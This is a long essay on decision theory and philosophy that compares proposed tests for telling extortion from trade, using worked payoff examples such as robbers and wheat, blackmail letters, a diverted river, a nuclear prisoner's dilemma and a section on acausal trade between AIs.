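Under the test, some very unpleasant demands are not extortion. Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction discussed robbers who tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. As one reader understood Yudkowsky's view, this isn't a threat in the technical sense if the robbers could get what they want by killing the farmers. The people in the fiction would therefore give in, even though they are known for refusing threats.

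Some invented numbers show where the line falls. Suppose all the wheat is worth 10 to the robbers, so that half is worth 5, and that an attack costs them 7 in injuries and lost men. Attacking and taking everything is worth 3. They would rather have half the wheat in peace, but they would attack farmers who never respond. The baseline is death, and handing over half the wheat is trade. If an attack costs the robbers 12, it is worth −2, and they would leave non-responsive farmers alone. The same words are then extortion. (If an attack cost less than 5, they would do better to skip the demand and take everything.)

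Another reader objected that this greatly weakens a policy of not giving in to threats. Robbers for whom an attack costs 12 have an incentive to act as though it cost 7. The farmers then have to estimate whether the robbers are bluffing, which is much harder than following a rule of refusing anyone who says "do this or I'll hurt you". Agents that never communicate can't bluff in speech, but the target still has to estimate the demander's real costs. If it gets them wrong, it either pays unnecessarily or suffers an attack it could have avoided.

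Debt is a less violent example of the problem. A forum commenter warned that people who make a policy of ignoring threats will have a bad time if they also ignore warnings such as "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". A lender would normally repossess the house even if the borrower was never going to pay, because it can sell the house. Losing the house is therefore the baseline, and keeping up the payments is better. Another participant made the same point about rent. A landlord evicts a non-paying tenant to get rent from somebody else, and would do so even if eviction had never persuaded anyone to pay.

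The test does not take into account that the borrower agreed to the loan. If the house were worth less than the legal costs of repossessing it, a lender thinking only of this borrower would not repossess, and its warning would count as extortion under the test, even though the borrower owed the same money under the same contract. In practice, the lender might repossess at a loss to deter other borrowers from defaulting.

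Criminal punishments also fall into two kinds. A state may imprison a burglar who can't be deterred, because he can't burgle houses while he is in prison. If that benefit justifies the expense of imprisoning him, the threat of prison isn't extortion under the test. A penalty meant only to frighten people into obeying is extortion, because the state would not bother to impose it on people who never respond to threats. In Yudkowsky's fiction, by one reader's account, the government accepts this consequence and imposes only penalties that it would have a reason to carry out once someone had broken the law.

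The baseline also leaves out customary household duties. In an example from the green-car discussion, a couple has always assumed that one partner does the laundry, and that partner now refuses to do it unless the other washes the dishes. Its proposer called this blackmail because it departs from custom. Someone replied that it was more like theft, because the partner refuses simply from disliking laundry. Under the test, the partner is offering a trade if they would skip the laundry even when the other never responds to demands.

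These results do at least answer Vladimir Nesov's question about what distinguishes a landslide from an opponent's decision algorithm. A landslide would hit a house whether or not the owner could respond, so the damage belongs in the baseline. An opponent's harmful act belongs there only if the opponent would do the same to an agent that never responds. Forum writers later made a similar point about a driver avoiding a rolling boulder. Swerving counts as giving in to a threat only if someone rolled the boulder because they expected drivers to swerve.

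### The siblings in the desert

One example from the green-car discussion involves a literal rock. Two siblings live in the open desert with their mother, who is trapped there and will die unless someone stays to shade her. Both siblings want to leave, but they also want her to live. One plans to go to Olympos, have fun, and send back some money and nymphs. The other leaves first, knowing the sibling left behind will feel forced to stay, and sends nothing.

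The sibling who leaves doesn't demand that the other stay, even though their mother's life depends on it. One reader therefore classed the case with theft, as a fait accompli, in which someone acts to another's disadvantage. That reader thought the real question was how to design a rational agent that others can't exploit in this way.

A target that refuses extortion and accepts trade can't apply that policy here, because there is no proposal to classify. The test can still be tried, but its result depends on which non-responsive agent stands in for the other sibling. The person who posed the example pointed out that a literal rock would shade the mother perfectly well, so the first sibling would leave it there. The departure then looks like something the sibling would have done in any case. But if the stand-in is a sibling who goes to Olympos no matter what, the first sibling would have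 to stay. On that version, the early departure makes sense only because the real sibling will respond to it.

Another reader compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If the second sibling still has time to answer, they could say "then I'll go anyway", which leaves the mother to die unless one of them backs down. If it is too late to answer, the first sibling is like a driver who has already smashed the steering column. A third reader appealed to a status quo. If one sibling had a settled expectation of leaving, such as a job offer, the other does wrong by leaving first. If the two had the idea together, the natural baseline is a coin toss.

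### Doing at least as well as a rock

The sibling who stays does worse than an agent that could not respond would have done. A sibling known to leave no matter what would have reached Olympos, and the mother would have had her shade. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, quotes Yudkowsky's general principle against this kind of loss, that a rational agent should do "at least as well for itself as a rock". Behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources, so an agent that does worse than a rock should copy it. Being able to respond helps an agent when an offer benefits both sides, but not when it faces a threat.

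Yudkowsky's example is another prisoner's dilemma with a bomb. Each player can cooperate, defect or press a button marked "Nuke". If either presses it, both get −100. The players are programs that can read each other's code, or political actors with a record of doing what they say. Armstrong's *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an early version, which it credits to Yudkowsky, and treats the nuclear outcome as infinitely bad. There, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

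The Baron threatens to use the bomb unless the Countess cooperates, and plans to defect if she does. She gives in, so he gets 5 and she gets 0. Without the bomb, the most he could get from her was mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

With −100 for the bomb and those payoffs for everything else, the test works as Yudkowsky intends. The Countess would defect if nothing depended on her choice, so her replacement is a rock that always defects. Against this rock, the demander gets 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating and −100 by pressing the button. It therefore defects, which sets the Countess's baseline at 1. Giving in to the nuclear threat would leave her with 0, so the threat is extortion. Accepting an offer to cooperate if she does would give her 3, so the offer is trade. A target that refuses the threat and accepts the offer never expects a lower payoff than the rock, as long as the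 demander predicts this and cares only about its own payoff in the game.

The post challenges that last condition. Its writer imagines having a good reason to nuke a rock that always defects: to show everyone else that turning into a rock is no protection. The demander accepts the loss from destroying an occasional rock because doing so keeps the other victims convinced that they should surrender. The game is then chicken, and the demander is itself a rock that never swerves. The writer asks whether the target will also refuse to swerve and get both of them nuked, or do "the sensible thing" and cooperate.

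Conditions that favor the strategy are easy to find. Suppose a demander would otherwise cooperate with everyone who responds, getting 3 from each, and defect against rocks, getting 1 from each. If it nukes every rock and all the others surrender, it gets 5 from each of them and −100 from each rock. Its average payoff rises if rocks make up less than 2/103 of the population, or about 1.9 per cent. But if many targets refuse, the demander suffers severe losses.

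Yudkowsky's principle has an exception for an opponent that wants to punish certain ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do it. The demander in the post seems to fit this exception, so it doesn't refute the principle, but it is a problem for the test. If the demander's best act against an agent that never responds is to press the button, because of the effect on others, the baseline falls from 1 to −100. Complying gives 0, which is more than the baseline, so the test counts the nuclear threat as an offer of trade. A lender who repossesses a worthless house to influence other borrowers changes the baseline in the same way.

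One repair is to replace everyone who might respond, not just the target, with a non-responsive agent. The demander then has no one to impress and never presses the button, so the baseline is 1 again and the threat is extortion. But a target that correctly identifies the threat as extortion and refuses still gets −100 from this demander, when it could have had 0.

Most replies to *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* discussed what to do about such a demander. One divided extortionists into those who turned to extortion because they predicted that the target would give in, and "natural" ones who would have done so anyway. Let x be the share of natural extortionists among all the players the target might meet. If the target always gives in, everyone else turns to extortion too, and the target always gets the exploited player's payoff, s. If the target refuses, it gets −100 from natural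 extortionists, but the others cooperate and it gets the cooperative payoff, c, from them. Refusing is better if x is below (c − s)/(c + 100). With the commenter's payoffs, this threshold is 7.27 per cent, which seemed far higher than the likely share of natural extortionists. With payoffs of 3 for cooperation and 0 for being exploited, it is about 2.9 per cent.

Commenters also looked for strategies between always refusing and always surrendering. A target could give in most of the time and refuse just often enough that extortion earns less than cooperation. With the payoffs above, refusing slightly more often than 2 times in 105 is enough, because the demander's expected payoff is then less than 3. Another commenter described a "Prudent Extorter", which leaves rocks alone and cooperates with others of its kind. It does better than the demander in the post, though the two destroy each other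 if they meet.

Another question was who counts as a natural extortionist. A demander might never have considered how this particular target decides. It might expect nearly everyone it meets to be a causal agent that gives in, and accept the risk of a nuclear war with the occasional rock or updateless agent. If such demanders count as natural, their share depends on how many other targets surrender, and no single target can lower it by resolving to refuse.

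## What the demander would do if the target did not exist

A demander that destroys rocks as a warning to others needs a rock to destroy. If the target isn't there at all, this motive disappears, and so does any pleasure the demander takes in the target's suffering. But there are three ways to imagine the two sides apart, and people easily run them together:

- The target does not exist. The demander keeps its preferences, its powers and its surroundings, apart from anything the target put there.
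- The demander does not exist. The target keeps what it has, apart from anything the demander gave it or did to it.
- Both exist but never make contact. Each keeps its preferences, possessions and history, and only the messages between them disappear.

In the river case, if the target did not exist, the demander would divert the river through an empty valley. If the demander did not exist, the river would stay where it is. If the two never made contact, the demander would divert the river and the target would lose its water without warning.

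### Removing the target

A target that does not exist has no welfare to compare with anything. The same difficulty came up in political philosophy over David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which measures how one person affects another by what the second could expect if the first were absent. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, point out that nobody can judge their own gains by imagining their own absence. Any meaning given to "better off in your own absence" would be the wrong one for that purpose.

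The way round this is to take only the demander's conduct from the world without the target, and to value that conduct in the real world by the real target's utility function. Let b₀ be the demander's best act when there is no target. As before, v is the target's payoff and r is what the target does if nothing depends on it. Then:

baseline = v(b₀, r)

In the river case, diverting the river would still gain the demander 2 if nobody lived downstream, so the baseline is −10 and paying 4 is trade. In the letters case, the demander would have no letters to publish if the target did not exist, so the baseline is 0 and the demand is extortion. Both results match those from the comparison with a non-responsive agent.

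The fence case has a different result. If the target had never existed, nobody would have put up the fence, so the road would be open and the demander would remove nothing and harm nobody. The same conduct in the real world leaves the fence standing, so the baseline is 0 and the demand for 4 is extortion. Under the non-responsive test, where the target exists but ignores the demand, the fence comes down and the same demand is trade.

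Removing the target also removes any trouble it has caused. A motorist who parks across a stranger's drive could complain of extortion when the stranger asks for money not to have the car towed, since without the motorist there would be no car to tow. It is unclear, too, what counts as the demander's conduct. The demander may have a policy of clearing whatever blocks its road, which it would hold even if the target did not exist, though it would never have to act on it. If we carry over the policy from that world instead of the act, the fence comes down, the baseline is −10 and the demand is trade again. This is awkward for a theory about agents that choose policies.

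For the robbers who want half the farmers' wheat, the absent-target test gives a more natural answer than the non-responsive test. Some of the robbers would attack even farmers who never respond, so the non-responsive test classes their demand as trade. The absent-target test classes it as extortion, however easy an attack would be, because without the farmers there would be no wheat and nobody to attack. It also classes the demand as extortion when the demander would publish the letters purely to enjoy the target's distress, since without the target there would be no distress to enjoy.

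The comparison goes wrong in the other direction when the demander is considerate. Suppose the river's owner would gain 2 by diverting it but would not do so if anyone lived downstream. In an empty valley the owner diverts the river, so the baseline is −10. Charging the target 4 to leave the river alone then counts as trade, even though the owner would never have diverted it with the target living there. If the baseline instead assumes a target that exists but never responds, the owner leaves the river alone, and the charge counts as extortion.

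### Removing the demander

In the discussion under Armstrong's decision tree, one commenter proposed looking at all the dealings between two parties, instead of a single branch of the tree, and asking whether you would regret ever having met the other party. An extortionist's victim would regret it because the extortionist created the problem and then sold relief from it, whereas someone who buys a thing they badly need would still need it if they had never met the seller.

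The commenter contrasted an insurer with a protection racket. An insurer may describe vividly what a fire would cost you, but does not create the risk of fire. A racket has to burn some people's property, or at least become credibly able to, before anyone will pay. The commenter concluded that tolerating extortion lets agents who cause harm survive. Another reader thought this was backwards, because the problem is the ability and willingness to cause harm, whether or not anyone makes money from it. A third was less sure of the contrast, because the Mafia did provide some benefits, and governments that run emergency services lock up people who don't pay the taxes that support them.

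The commenter mentioned both never having met the extortionist and the extortionist never having been there. These differ in the river case. The target would have lost its water anyway if it had never met the demander, but the river would have kept flowing if the demander had never existed. In the second case, the baseline is therefore 0 and paying 4 is extortion.

Many people would agree with this result. The demander is the only source of the danger, and the target pays for water it would otherwise have had for free. The target doesn't need to find out whether the demander really gains 2 from the diversion or is only pretending to. Changing its own preferences doesn't help the altered demander either, since the letters would have stayed private if that demander did not exist.

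But in the river case, a target that refuses to pay loses 10 instead of 4, because this demander has reason to act even without the money. The demander also ends up with 2 instead of 4. So if the demand counts as extortion, a target that refuses extortion will turn down a deal that both sides prefer to the result of refusing. Someone's existence can also make people worse off without giving them grounds for complaint. If a neighbour wants to build a tall house on his own land that would spoil the view, most people would not call it extortion for him to accept money to build a lower one. Hubin and Lambeth give the example of a bounty hunter who returns a fugitive to the person the fugitive injured. The fugitive would have stayed free if the hunter had not existed, yet the hunter seems to do nothing wrong.

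Gauthier's own rule forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". The other person is worse off if they would have had more in your absence, and you are better off if you would have had less in theirs. Gauthier applies the rule to two people who fish the same river. The one upstream dumps waste that kills fish downstream, but he would dump it even if nobody lived there, so under the rule he isn't taking advantage of anyone. Hubin and Lambeth remark that many readers would take this as evidence that the rule is too weak.

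Given the numbers in the river case, Gauthier's rule permits the demander to divert the river but not to demand 4 for desisting. The demander gains 2 from the diversion whether or not the target exists. If it takes 4 to desist, it does better than it would if the target did not exist, and the target, at −4, does worse than it would if the demander did not exist. The rule would allow a price of 2, which only makes up for what the demander gives up. The rule therefore limits the price, which neither kind of absence does as a baseline on its own.

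Imagining the demander absent raises two further problems, both of which Hubin and Lambeth found in Gauthier's account. One is that somebody worse may take the demander's place. They imagine two slave owners, one cruel and the other crueller. If the first were absent, the second would own all the slaves, so by this comparison the first does not make his slaves worse off. If a second blackmailer would have obtained the letters and charged 6, the baseline falls to −6, and paying the first blackmailer 4 becomes trade. A substitute can also raise the baseline. If someone else would have sold the buyer the object for £500, she would have gained £500 without this seller. The price of £900 leaves her only £100 ahead, so it becomes extortion.

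The other problem is how long an absence to imagine. A child would not exist without its parents, so if "absent" means "never existed", a parent could do the child terrible harm without leaving it worse off than the baseline. If the absence lasts only a moment, too many acts count as wrong. For example, if two people who have helped each other for years compete for the same object, the loser would have been better off had the winner been away that day.

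### Removing the contact

A baseline that leaves both parties in place avoids these problems, and the law has a version of it. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, asks why threatening to do something lawful is sometimes illegal. He argues that a threat is unlawfully coercive only if it is "contrived", meaning that the threatened action would not have happened if no threat could have been made. By this test, the man with the letters makes a contrived threat, while the owner who would divert the river anyway gives a warning.

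The table compares the three baselines. "Absent" means that the target never existed. The sale example assumes that nobody else would have sold the object. In the last column, the altered demander has already changed its preferences.

| Case | Target absent | Demander absent | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0: extortion | 0: extortion | 0: extortion |
| River | −10: trade | 0: extortion | −10: trade |
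| Altered demander | 0: extortion | 0: extortion | −10: trade |
| Fence | 0: extortion | 0: extortion | −10: trade |
| Sale | 0: trade | 0: trade | 0: trade |

The baseline could be what would happen if the parties never met, or what would happen if they met and failed to agree. *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) discusses this choice as it arises for contractarians, philosophers who derive the rules of justice from what rational people would agree to. It attributes the first baseline to Gauthier and argues for the second. In the letters case, the target gets 0 if the two never meet, but −10 if they meet, fail to agree and the demander publishes. Paying 4 leaves the target worse off than the first baseline and better off than the second.

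A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggested that the default is just what would happen if the other person never communicated with you. Someone objected that the other person did communicate, as the result of a more or less deterministic decision process. If we assume something false about that process, why doesn't it follow that the Moon is made of cheese? (The objection is about how to reason from an event known not to have happened, which is a problem for other baselines too.)

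The thread offered two answers. One was to compare what the target could expect just before the message with what it can expect just after, so that a demand is a bad surprise and an offer is a good one. The other was to imagine the most similar world without the message. This world starts out the same as ours before the contact, except for a small change in the other person's brain that makes them decide not to get in touch.

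These answers can differ in the river case. In the most similar world without a message, the demander still diverts the river, so the baseline is −10. But if the target had thought there was only a 20 per cent chance of losing the river, it expected to lose 2, and after the message the best it can do is lose 4. The message is then a bad surprise, even though paying is better than what would have happened without the message. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the target had put the chance below 40 per cent.

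Neither answer helps with an acausal demand, because there is no message to remove. The world without communication is the actual world, where the demander already has a policy of publishing the letters unless the target pays. The target gets −10 there if it refuses and −4 if it pays. With either number as the baseline, paying 4 counts as trade, and so does meeting any other acausal demand that the target has a reason to meet. There is also no bad surprise, unless it is the moment the target works out the demander's policy.

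A comment under Armstrong's decision tree suggested removing a belief instead of a message, so that the default is what the demander would do if it did not think extortion or trade was possible. This default does apply to acausal demands. One reply called it a good definition but expected it to be hard to evaluate honestly. In the five cases, it requires the same calculation as the non-responsive agent baseline, because a demander that thinks it cannot influence the target has no reason to treat the target differently from a rock.

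### Non-existence in work on acausal trade

Nobody writing about acausal trade appears to have developed non-existence into a baseline for classifying demands. The closest work is Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers*, a short forum post from 2015, which uses an agent's non-existence to stop AIs from trading acausally.

In the post's example, two AIs are out of contact. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples. Each can make either ten of the items the other values or one of its own. Since they reason identically, each expects the other to choose as it does, so each makes the other's items and gets ten of the items it values instead of one.

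Armstrong then changes what Clippy values. Let p be the number of paperclips, and let X be the event that turns Clippy on, which is almost certain to happen. Clippy's new utility is:

p′ = p − E(p | not X)

The second term is the expected number of paperclips if Clippy had never been turned on. Stapley cannot tell whether Clippy is on, so a cooperating Stapley makes ten paperclips either way, and p′ is about 10 − 10 = 0. If each agent makes its own item, there is one paperclip with Clippy and none without it, so p′ = 1. If the same change is made to Stapley, both agents stop cooperating.

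The formula fails as a way of classifying demands because it rejects everything. Suppose the target in the letters case has its utility changed according to the formula. If its policy is to pay, the demander predicts payment and keeps quiet even in the world where the target was never turned on and no payment comes. That world is worth 0 to the target, so paying scores −4 − 0 = −4. If its policy is to refuse and the demander publishes, the letters come out in both worlds, so refusing scores −10 − (−10) = 0 and the target refuses. The target also refuses an acausal version of the sale, where the seller hands over the object on predicting payment, because buying scores £100 − £1,000 = −£900 and refusing scores 0.

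The absent-target baseline differs in that the demander knows there is no target and acts accordingly. One commenter on Armstrong's post raised the case of agents who can check whether the other agent exists. If Stapley could check, it would make no paperclips for a missing Clippy, so cooperation would be worth 10 − 0 = 10 to Clippy and the trade would resume.

Another commenter objected that the formula only moves the difficulty of defining "I" into the definition of X. The reply was that events are easier to define than identities. X can be as simple as a button press that turns the AI on, and "not X" then means the AI was never started, so it is clear how long an absence to imagine. Commenters also worried that an agent with the new utility would replace the others with its own subagents, so that everything they made counted as its own doing.

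Armstrong later limited the claim. In a 2019 post, *“Fully” acausal trade*, he writes that the method works against a copy of yourself in the next universe but fails against a copy in the next room, because the two of you will interact after deciding. In a separate series on acausal trade, he gives each agent a probability of existing, which affects how much the others will do for it. He also mentions avoiding extortion as a perennial problem there, alongside dividing the gains from trade.

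## Whether the target gains by being known to refuse

The commenter on Armstrong's decision tree who proposed removing a belief had earlier suggested a different test: a target of extortion is better off if others know that it won't respond, while a target of trade is better off if they know that it will. This test compares how well the target does when demanders expect it to refuse with how well it does when they expect it to respond.

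A reader replied that this was just another word for the default, meaning what would have happened if the other side had decided not to extort or trade. The commenter disagreed, saying that the right comparison is with what would happen if the target behaved differently, or if others believed that it would.

A comment under *Implicit extortion*, a forum post about manipulating programs that learn from experience, also offers this idea as a possible definition. You are worse off if people expect you to pay extortioners, and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. Neither comment formalizes the idea, and the earlier commenter doubts that anyone yet understands decision theory well enough to state it cleanly.

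### Comparing two policies

Let K be the kind of demand in question. Let V(π) be the target's expected utility if it follows the policy π and everyone who might make a demand of kind K predicts this correctly. The demand is extortion if:

V(refuse K) > V(comply with K)

If the target doesn't gain by being known to refuse, the interaction is trade. "Known to refuse" means only that demanders predict the refusal and then do whatever serves them best, so the target doesn't have to announce anything. If the target can't tell which demander it faces, V is an average over the possible demanders, and whether the target gains depends on how likely it thinks each one is.

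V includes the policy's effect on whether anyone makes the demand. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to her. She demands $1,000. Once she is certain to press the button unless he pays, Bob can have $9,000 or nothing. But if she had known he would refuse, she would have had no reason to spend the $500, and he would have kept his $10,000. Bob does better by being known to refuse than by paying, so her demand is extortion under this test.

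The $9,000 figure for a Bob who is known to comply is too high if Alice can ask again next week. One reader of Armstrong's 2013 post thought that repetition might distinguish blackmail from trade, since the man with the letters can come back for more money while the seller has only one object to sell. Armstrong replied that handing over the letters in exchange for the money would still be blackmail. Under the policy test, repeated demands make compliance more expensive, but a single demand can still be extortion.

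A reader of a 2011 forum story put the same point in terms of probability. In the story, aliens torture simulated people and will continue until humanity marches its citizens into death camps. The reader argued that humanity should ask how its willingness to surrender affects the chance of receiving such an ultimatum. If that willingness has no effect, surrendering may be right.

In the letters case, let q be the chance that the letters become public if the target is known to refuse, and s the chance that the target has to pay if it is known to comply. Refusing is worth −10q and complying −4s, so refusing is better if q is less than 0.4s. If the demander loses by publishing and correctly predicts a refusal, q is zero.

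### What counts as a demand of the same kind

The choice of K can change the result. If K covers only a demand that has already arrived, from a demander who is sure to follow through, refusing can't prevent anything. In the letters case, the target would then compare −10 with −4, and the demand would count as trade. If K covers every conditional proposal, the result has to be the same for blackmailers and shopkeepers. K therefore has to be wide enough to include demands that nobody has made yet, but narrow enough for the target to treat different proposals differently.

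*Extortion and trade negotiations* has an example that shows how much can depend on this. A photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back for a lot of money, which Armstrong calls the purest example of blackmail. He then varies the story:

- The couple happen to be in a shot of other people, and the photographer charges them for suppressing it.
- The photographer deliberately works in places where such couples meet, to earn some extra cash.
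- Photographers don't choose these places for that reason, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit and change jobs, so only the ones who work there are left.

Suppose the photographer would publish all the pictures if he weren't paid. If the couple are in the shot by accident, being known to refuse would not have kept them out of it, so the fee is trade. If the photographer came for the money, he would have had no reason to come if couples were known to refuse, so the fee is extortion.

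In the last version, no photographer responds to what any one couple would do. A couple considering only its own policy would find that refusing leads to publication and class the fee as trade. But if all such couples were known to refuse, these photographers would lose their advantage over the others, and fewer couples would end up in the pictures. The fee might then be extortion. The comparison with a rock leaves out this effect because it covers only what one existing photographer would do to one couple that never responds.

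The target also has to recognise which demands belong to K. *Implicit extortion* describes a manipulator who makes no threat but does damage whenever the target fails to act as the manipulator wants. Suppose the manipulator wants $100 each time and spends $500 on each attack, which causes $150 of harm. The target is a program that learns by trial and error. It has learned to pay, but still tries refusing one time in ten. Over ten occasions the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 on one attack, a profit of $400, while the program loses $1,050. If the program had been known always to refuse, ten attacks would have cost the manipulator $5,000 and earned nothing, so the manipulator would have had no reason to begin.

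The program's only information is that paying costs $100 and refusing costs $150. According to the post, even an updateless agent would pay if it didn't realise that another agent was behind the pattern, because it would miss the link between its willingness to pay and the attacks. A company whose customers get angry whenever it changes a product may not be able to tell whether they dislike the changes or a rival is organising smear campaigns.

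A sceptical reader of the post asked how to classify three ordinary demands. The first, "pay me $5 or I won't give you this hamburger", is trade, because a customer who is known to refuse goes without the hamburger. The second, a demand for $60 not to put a lock on your storage unit, is extortion if the lock is useful only for making you pay. In the third, a café warns that your latte "might be made with a little less care" if you don't tip every day. If the staff save their effort for people who tip, never tipping gets you the careless latte, and the tip buys a better one. If they take extra trouble to spoil the drink, they would have no reason to do so for a customer they know won't tip whatever they do.

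### Wishing one had committed to refuse

The discussion of the alien story also produced a definition based on what the target would wish it had done. Someone had suggested that trade exchanges one benefit for another, while extortion offers to withhold a harm in return for a benefit. Another participant answered with the example of a noisy neighbour who wants $10 to turn his music down. This is trade if he just likes loud music, even though he is offering to stop a harm, but extortion if he plays it loudly so that people will pay him to stop. Either way, you can put up with the noise or pay $10 for silence. But you would have had silence for free if the extorting neighbour had known that nobody would pay.

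The participant then proposed that an offer is extortion if the demander knows that the target would probably have done best had the demander treated the offer in advance as certain to be rejected. The target could rationally wish to have clearly committed to rejecting such an offer.

The 2011 definition adds a condition about what the demander knows, which the policy test does not include. A landlord who raises the rent without realising that the tenant would have gained by committing to refuse is not an extortioner under the 2011 definition, but may be one under the policy test.

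*Gains from trade*, a forum post mainly about how to divide the benefits of a deal, makes a similar point about the other side's commitments. You would want someone to be able to make you a credible offer, because that improves the status quo, but not a credible threat, because that worsens it. The post leaves open how to establish the status quo, though it allows that some improved version of updateless reasoning might derive it from first principles. The policy test is an attempt at something like this, since it compares two outcomes that the target can calculate.

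### The five cases

The table assumes that the target either refuses the whole proposal or accepts it.

| Case | Target known to refuse | Target known to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0 | −4 | Extortion |
| River | −10 | −4 | Trade |
| Altered demander, policy known before the change | 0 | −4 | Extortion |
| Altered demander, policy known only after the change | −10 | −4 | Trade |
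| Fence | −10 | −4 | Trade |
| Sale | 0 | +£100 | Trade |

In the river case, the demander diverts the river whatever the target's policy, so paying saves the target 6. The original comment makes a similar allowance for unavoidable harm, saying that if someone is going to hit you anyway, it is good to have the option of paying them a little to hit you less hard.

The demander must decide whether to spend 3 on changing its preferences. If it knows that the target will refuse even after the change, it saves the money and keeps quiet. If it knows that the target will pay in any case, it doesn't need to change either, because the original threat already earns it 4. It has a reason to change only if it expects the target to refuse the original demand and pay the altered one. A target behaves this way if it applies the test only after the change, because by then a refusal leads to publication.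 That target ends up with −4, whereas a policy of refusing altered demanders as well would have left it with 0.

For an acausal demand, "before the change" again refers to the order of reasoning, so the demander must consider the target's policy when deciding whether to alter itself.

These results match those of the non-responsive agent test, because a demander treats a target known to refuse everything as it would treat a rock. The demander that destroys rocks to intimidate everyone else would also destroy known refusers, so both tests wrongly class its threat as trade.

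### Hard bargaining

A buyer can also refuse selectively. Suppose the buyer in the sale case is known to refuse any price above £500. The seller would rather have £500 than keep an object worth £9 to him, so he sells at £500 and the buyer gains £500. A buyer who is known to pay £900 gains only £100. The buyer does better by being known to refuse, so the demand for £900 is extortion.

A price of £500 is also extortion under the same test, because a buyer who is known to refuse anything above £10 gains £990. The same argument applies to any price noticeably above £9. It also applies to the buyer's offers. A seller who is known to refuse anything below £900 gains £891, against £491 if he is known to accept £500, so the buyer's offer of £500 extorts the seller, and each side can be extorting the other in the same negotiation.

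The river and fence cases change as well. The demander gives up 2 by leaving the river alone, so it would accept slightly more than 2. A target known to pay at most 3 gets −3 instead of −4, which makes the demand for 4 extortion. In general, once selective refusal is possible, a demand is extortion whenever the price is noticeably higher than the least the demander would take, so only deals that leave the demander almost no gain count as trade.

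This problem came up in 2013 in the comments on Armstrong's post. Oscar Cunningham proposed that your commitment is blackmail if it makes me wish I had already committed to refuse what you want if you made it, and had let you know. Armstrong answered that this was the problem, since "every example I've come up with is covered by that definition". The Countess could wish she had committed never to pay for the letters, but she could also wish she had committed never to pay more than a token price for the sandal. After more thought, Cunningham decided that the whole problem was how to divide the gains from trade.

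The original comment shows the same difficulty from the trader's side. Its writer would like people to trade with them without committing in advance to taking 90 per cent of the gains, or even 10 per cent. Anyone can wish for a better deal than the one offered, so we can't use that wish to tell which deals are extortion.

In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong himself still separates extortion from brinksmanship by the default point. He describes extortion as "give me something I want or I'll hurt you" and brinksmanship as a threat to blow up a deal unless the other side offers more, in both cases even at a cost to the person making the threat. A seller who would gain by selling an object for £500 but threatens to keep it unless he gets £900 is practising brinksmanship. If he would give way to a buyer who is known to resist, she gains by being known to resist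 him, just as she gains by being known to resist blackmail.

Some forum writers accepted the consequence. Wedrifid held that offers and threats differ, but that negotiation and extortion are equivalent when the question is how to distribute the gains from trade. Wedrifid suggested elsewhere that calling something blackmail is how deciding to defect in an ultimatum game feels from the inside, but described this suggestion as about two-thirds serious and acknowledged that people sometimes pay while still calling the demand extortion. Vladimir Nesov found the account satisfactory because it explains why people bring in fairness when they identify blackmail.

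A later discussion suggested that many real cases are a blend of extortion and trade. The river demand is one. Of the 4 that the target pays, 2 makes up for what the demander gives up, and the target could have avoided nearly all of the other 2 by being known as a hard bargainer. On this view, the issue is how much of a demand is extortion, not whether it is, but all of the demander's profit still counts as extorted.

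These calculations also assume that the seller gives way once he knows the buyer's policy. Yudkowsky described such a seller in the comments on Armstrong's post. In his example, a buyer alters its own source code so that it will pay at most 10 per cent of what the object is worth to it, and shows the seller the change. A seller that is a causal agent then sells, since 10 per cent is better than nothing. Wedrifid pointed out that this trick changes little if the seller also chooses by policy.

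Suppose the seller will insist on £900 whatever the buyer's policy is. A buyer known to refuse anything above £500 gets nothing, while a compliant buyer gains £100, so the demand for £900 is now trade. If the seller were less stubborn and would have settled for less, the same demand would be extortion, even though he would still value the object at £9.

### Housework, hostages and handbags

Readers of the 2011 definition found a different kind of case, in which the target refuses outright and the definition still seems to give the wrong answer. In one example, Alice and Bob share a flat, and Alice has been doing all the housework. She cares slightly more about cleanliness than Bob does, so the mess always bothers her first. She says she will go on strike unless Bob does half. Bob realises too late that he should have committed never to do any housework, because then she would never have been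 tempted to threaten a strike. Under the definition, Alice is extorting him.

The definition's proposer answered that such a commitment might not have helped. Alice might have moved out, evicted Bob or stopped cleaning anyway, because she preferred a messy but just household to a clean but unjust one. Even so, the proposer was "almost convinced" that the definition was faulty.

Suppose, for example, that each of them values a clean flat at 6 and the effort of doing all the housework at −4.

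| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice does all the housework | 2 | 6 |
| They share it | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody does it | 0 | 0 |

If Bob is known to refuse, Alice carries on alone, because 2 is better than 0. Bob gets 6 by refusing and 4 by complying, so her demand is extortion. If Alice resents the unfairness enough that it lowers her payoff by 3 whenever she does all the work, working alone is worth −1 to her and she would stop. Bob would then get 0 by refusing, so the same demand is trade. Whether this test classes her demand as extortion or trade therefore depends on how much she resents the unfairness.

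Other baselines have the same trouble with this example. Under the old arrangement Bob had a clean flat for no work, so the patient Alice's demand also counts as extortion against a baseline taken from the past. It counts as extortion under the non-responsive agent test too, because she would still clean if Bob were replaced by a rock. People who side with Alice are probably comparing her demand with a fair division of the work.

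In another counterexample, a kidnapper will kill a hostage unless he gets a million dollars and safe passage. The negotiator says she will kill him if he kills the hostage and spare him if he lets the hostage go. The kidnapper now wishes he had hired a third party to kill the hostage automatically if the money didn't arrive, someone whose professional reputation depends on following the original instructions. That would have strengthened his position, so the negotiator counts as an extortioner by this test.

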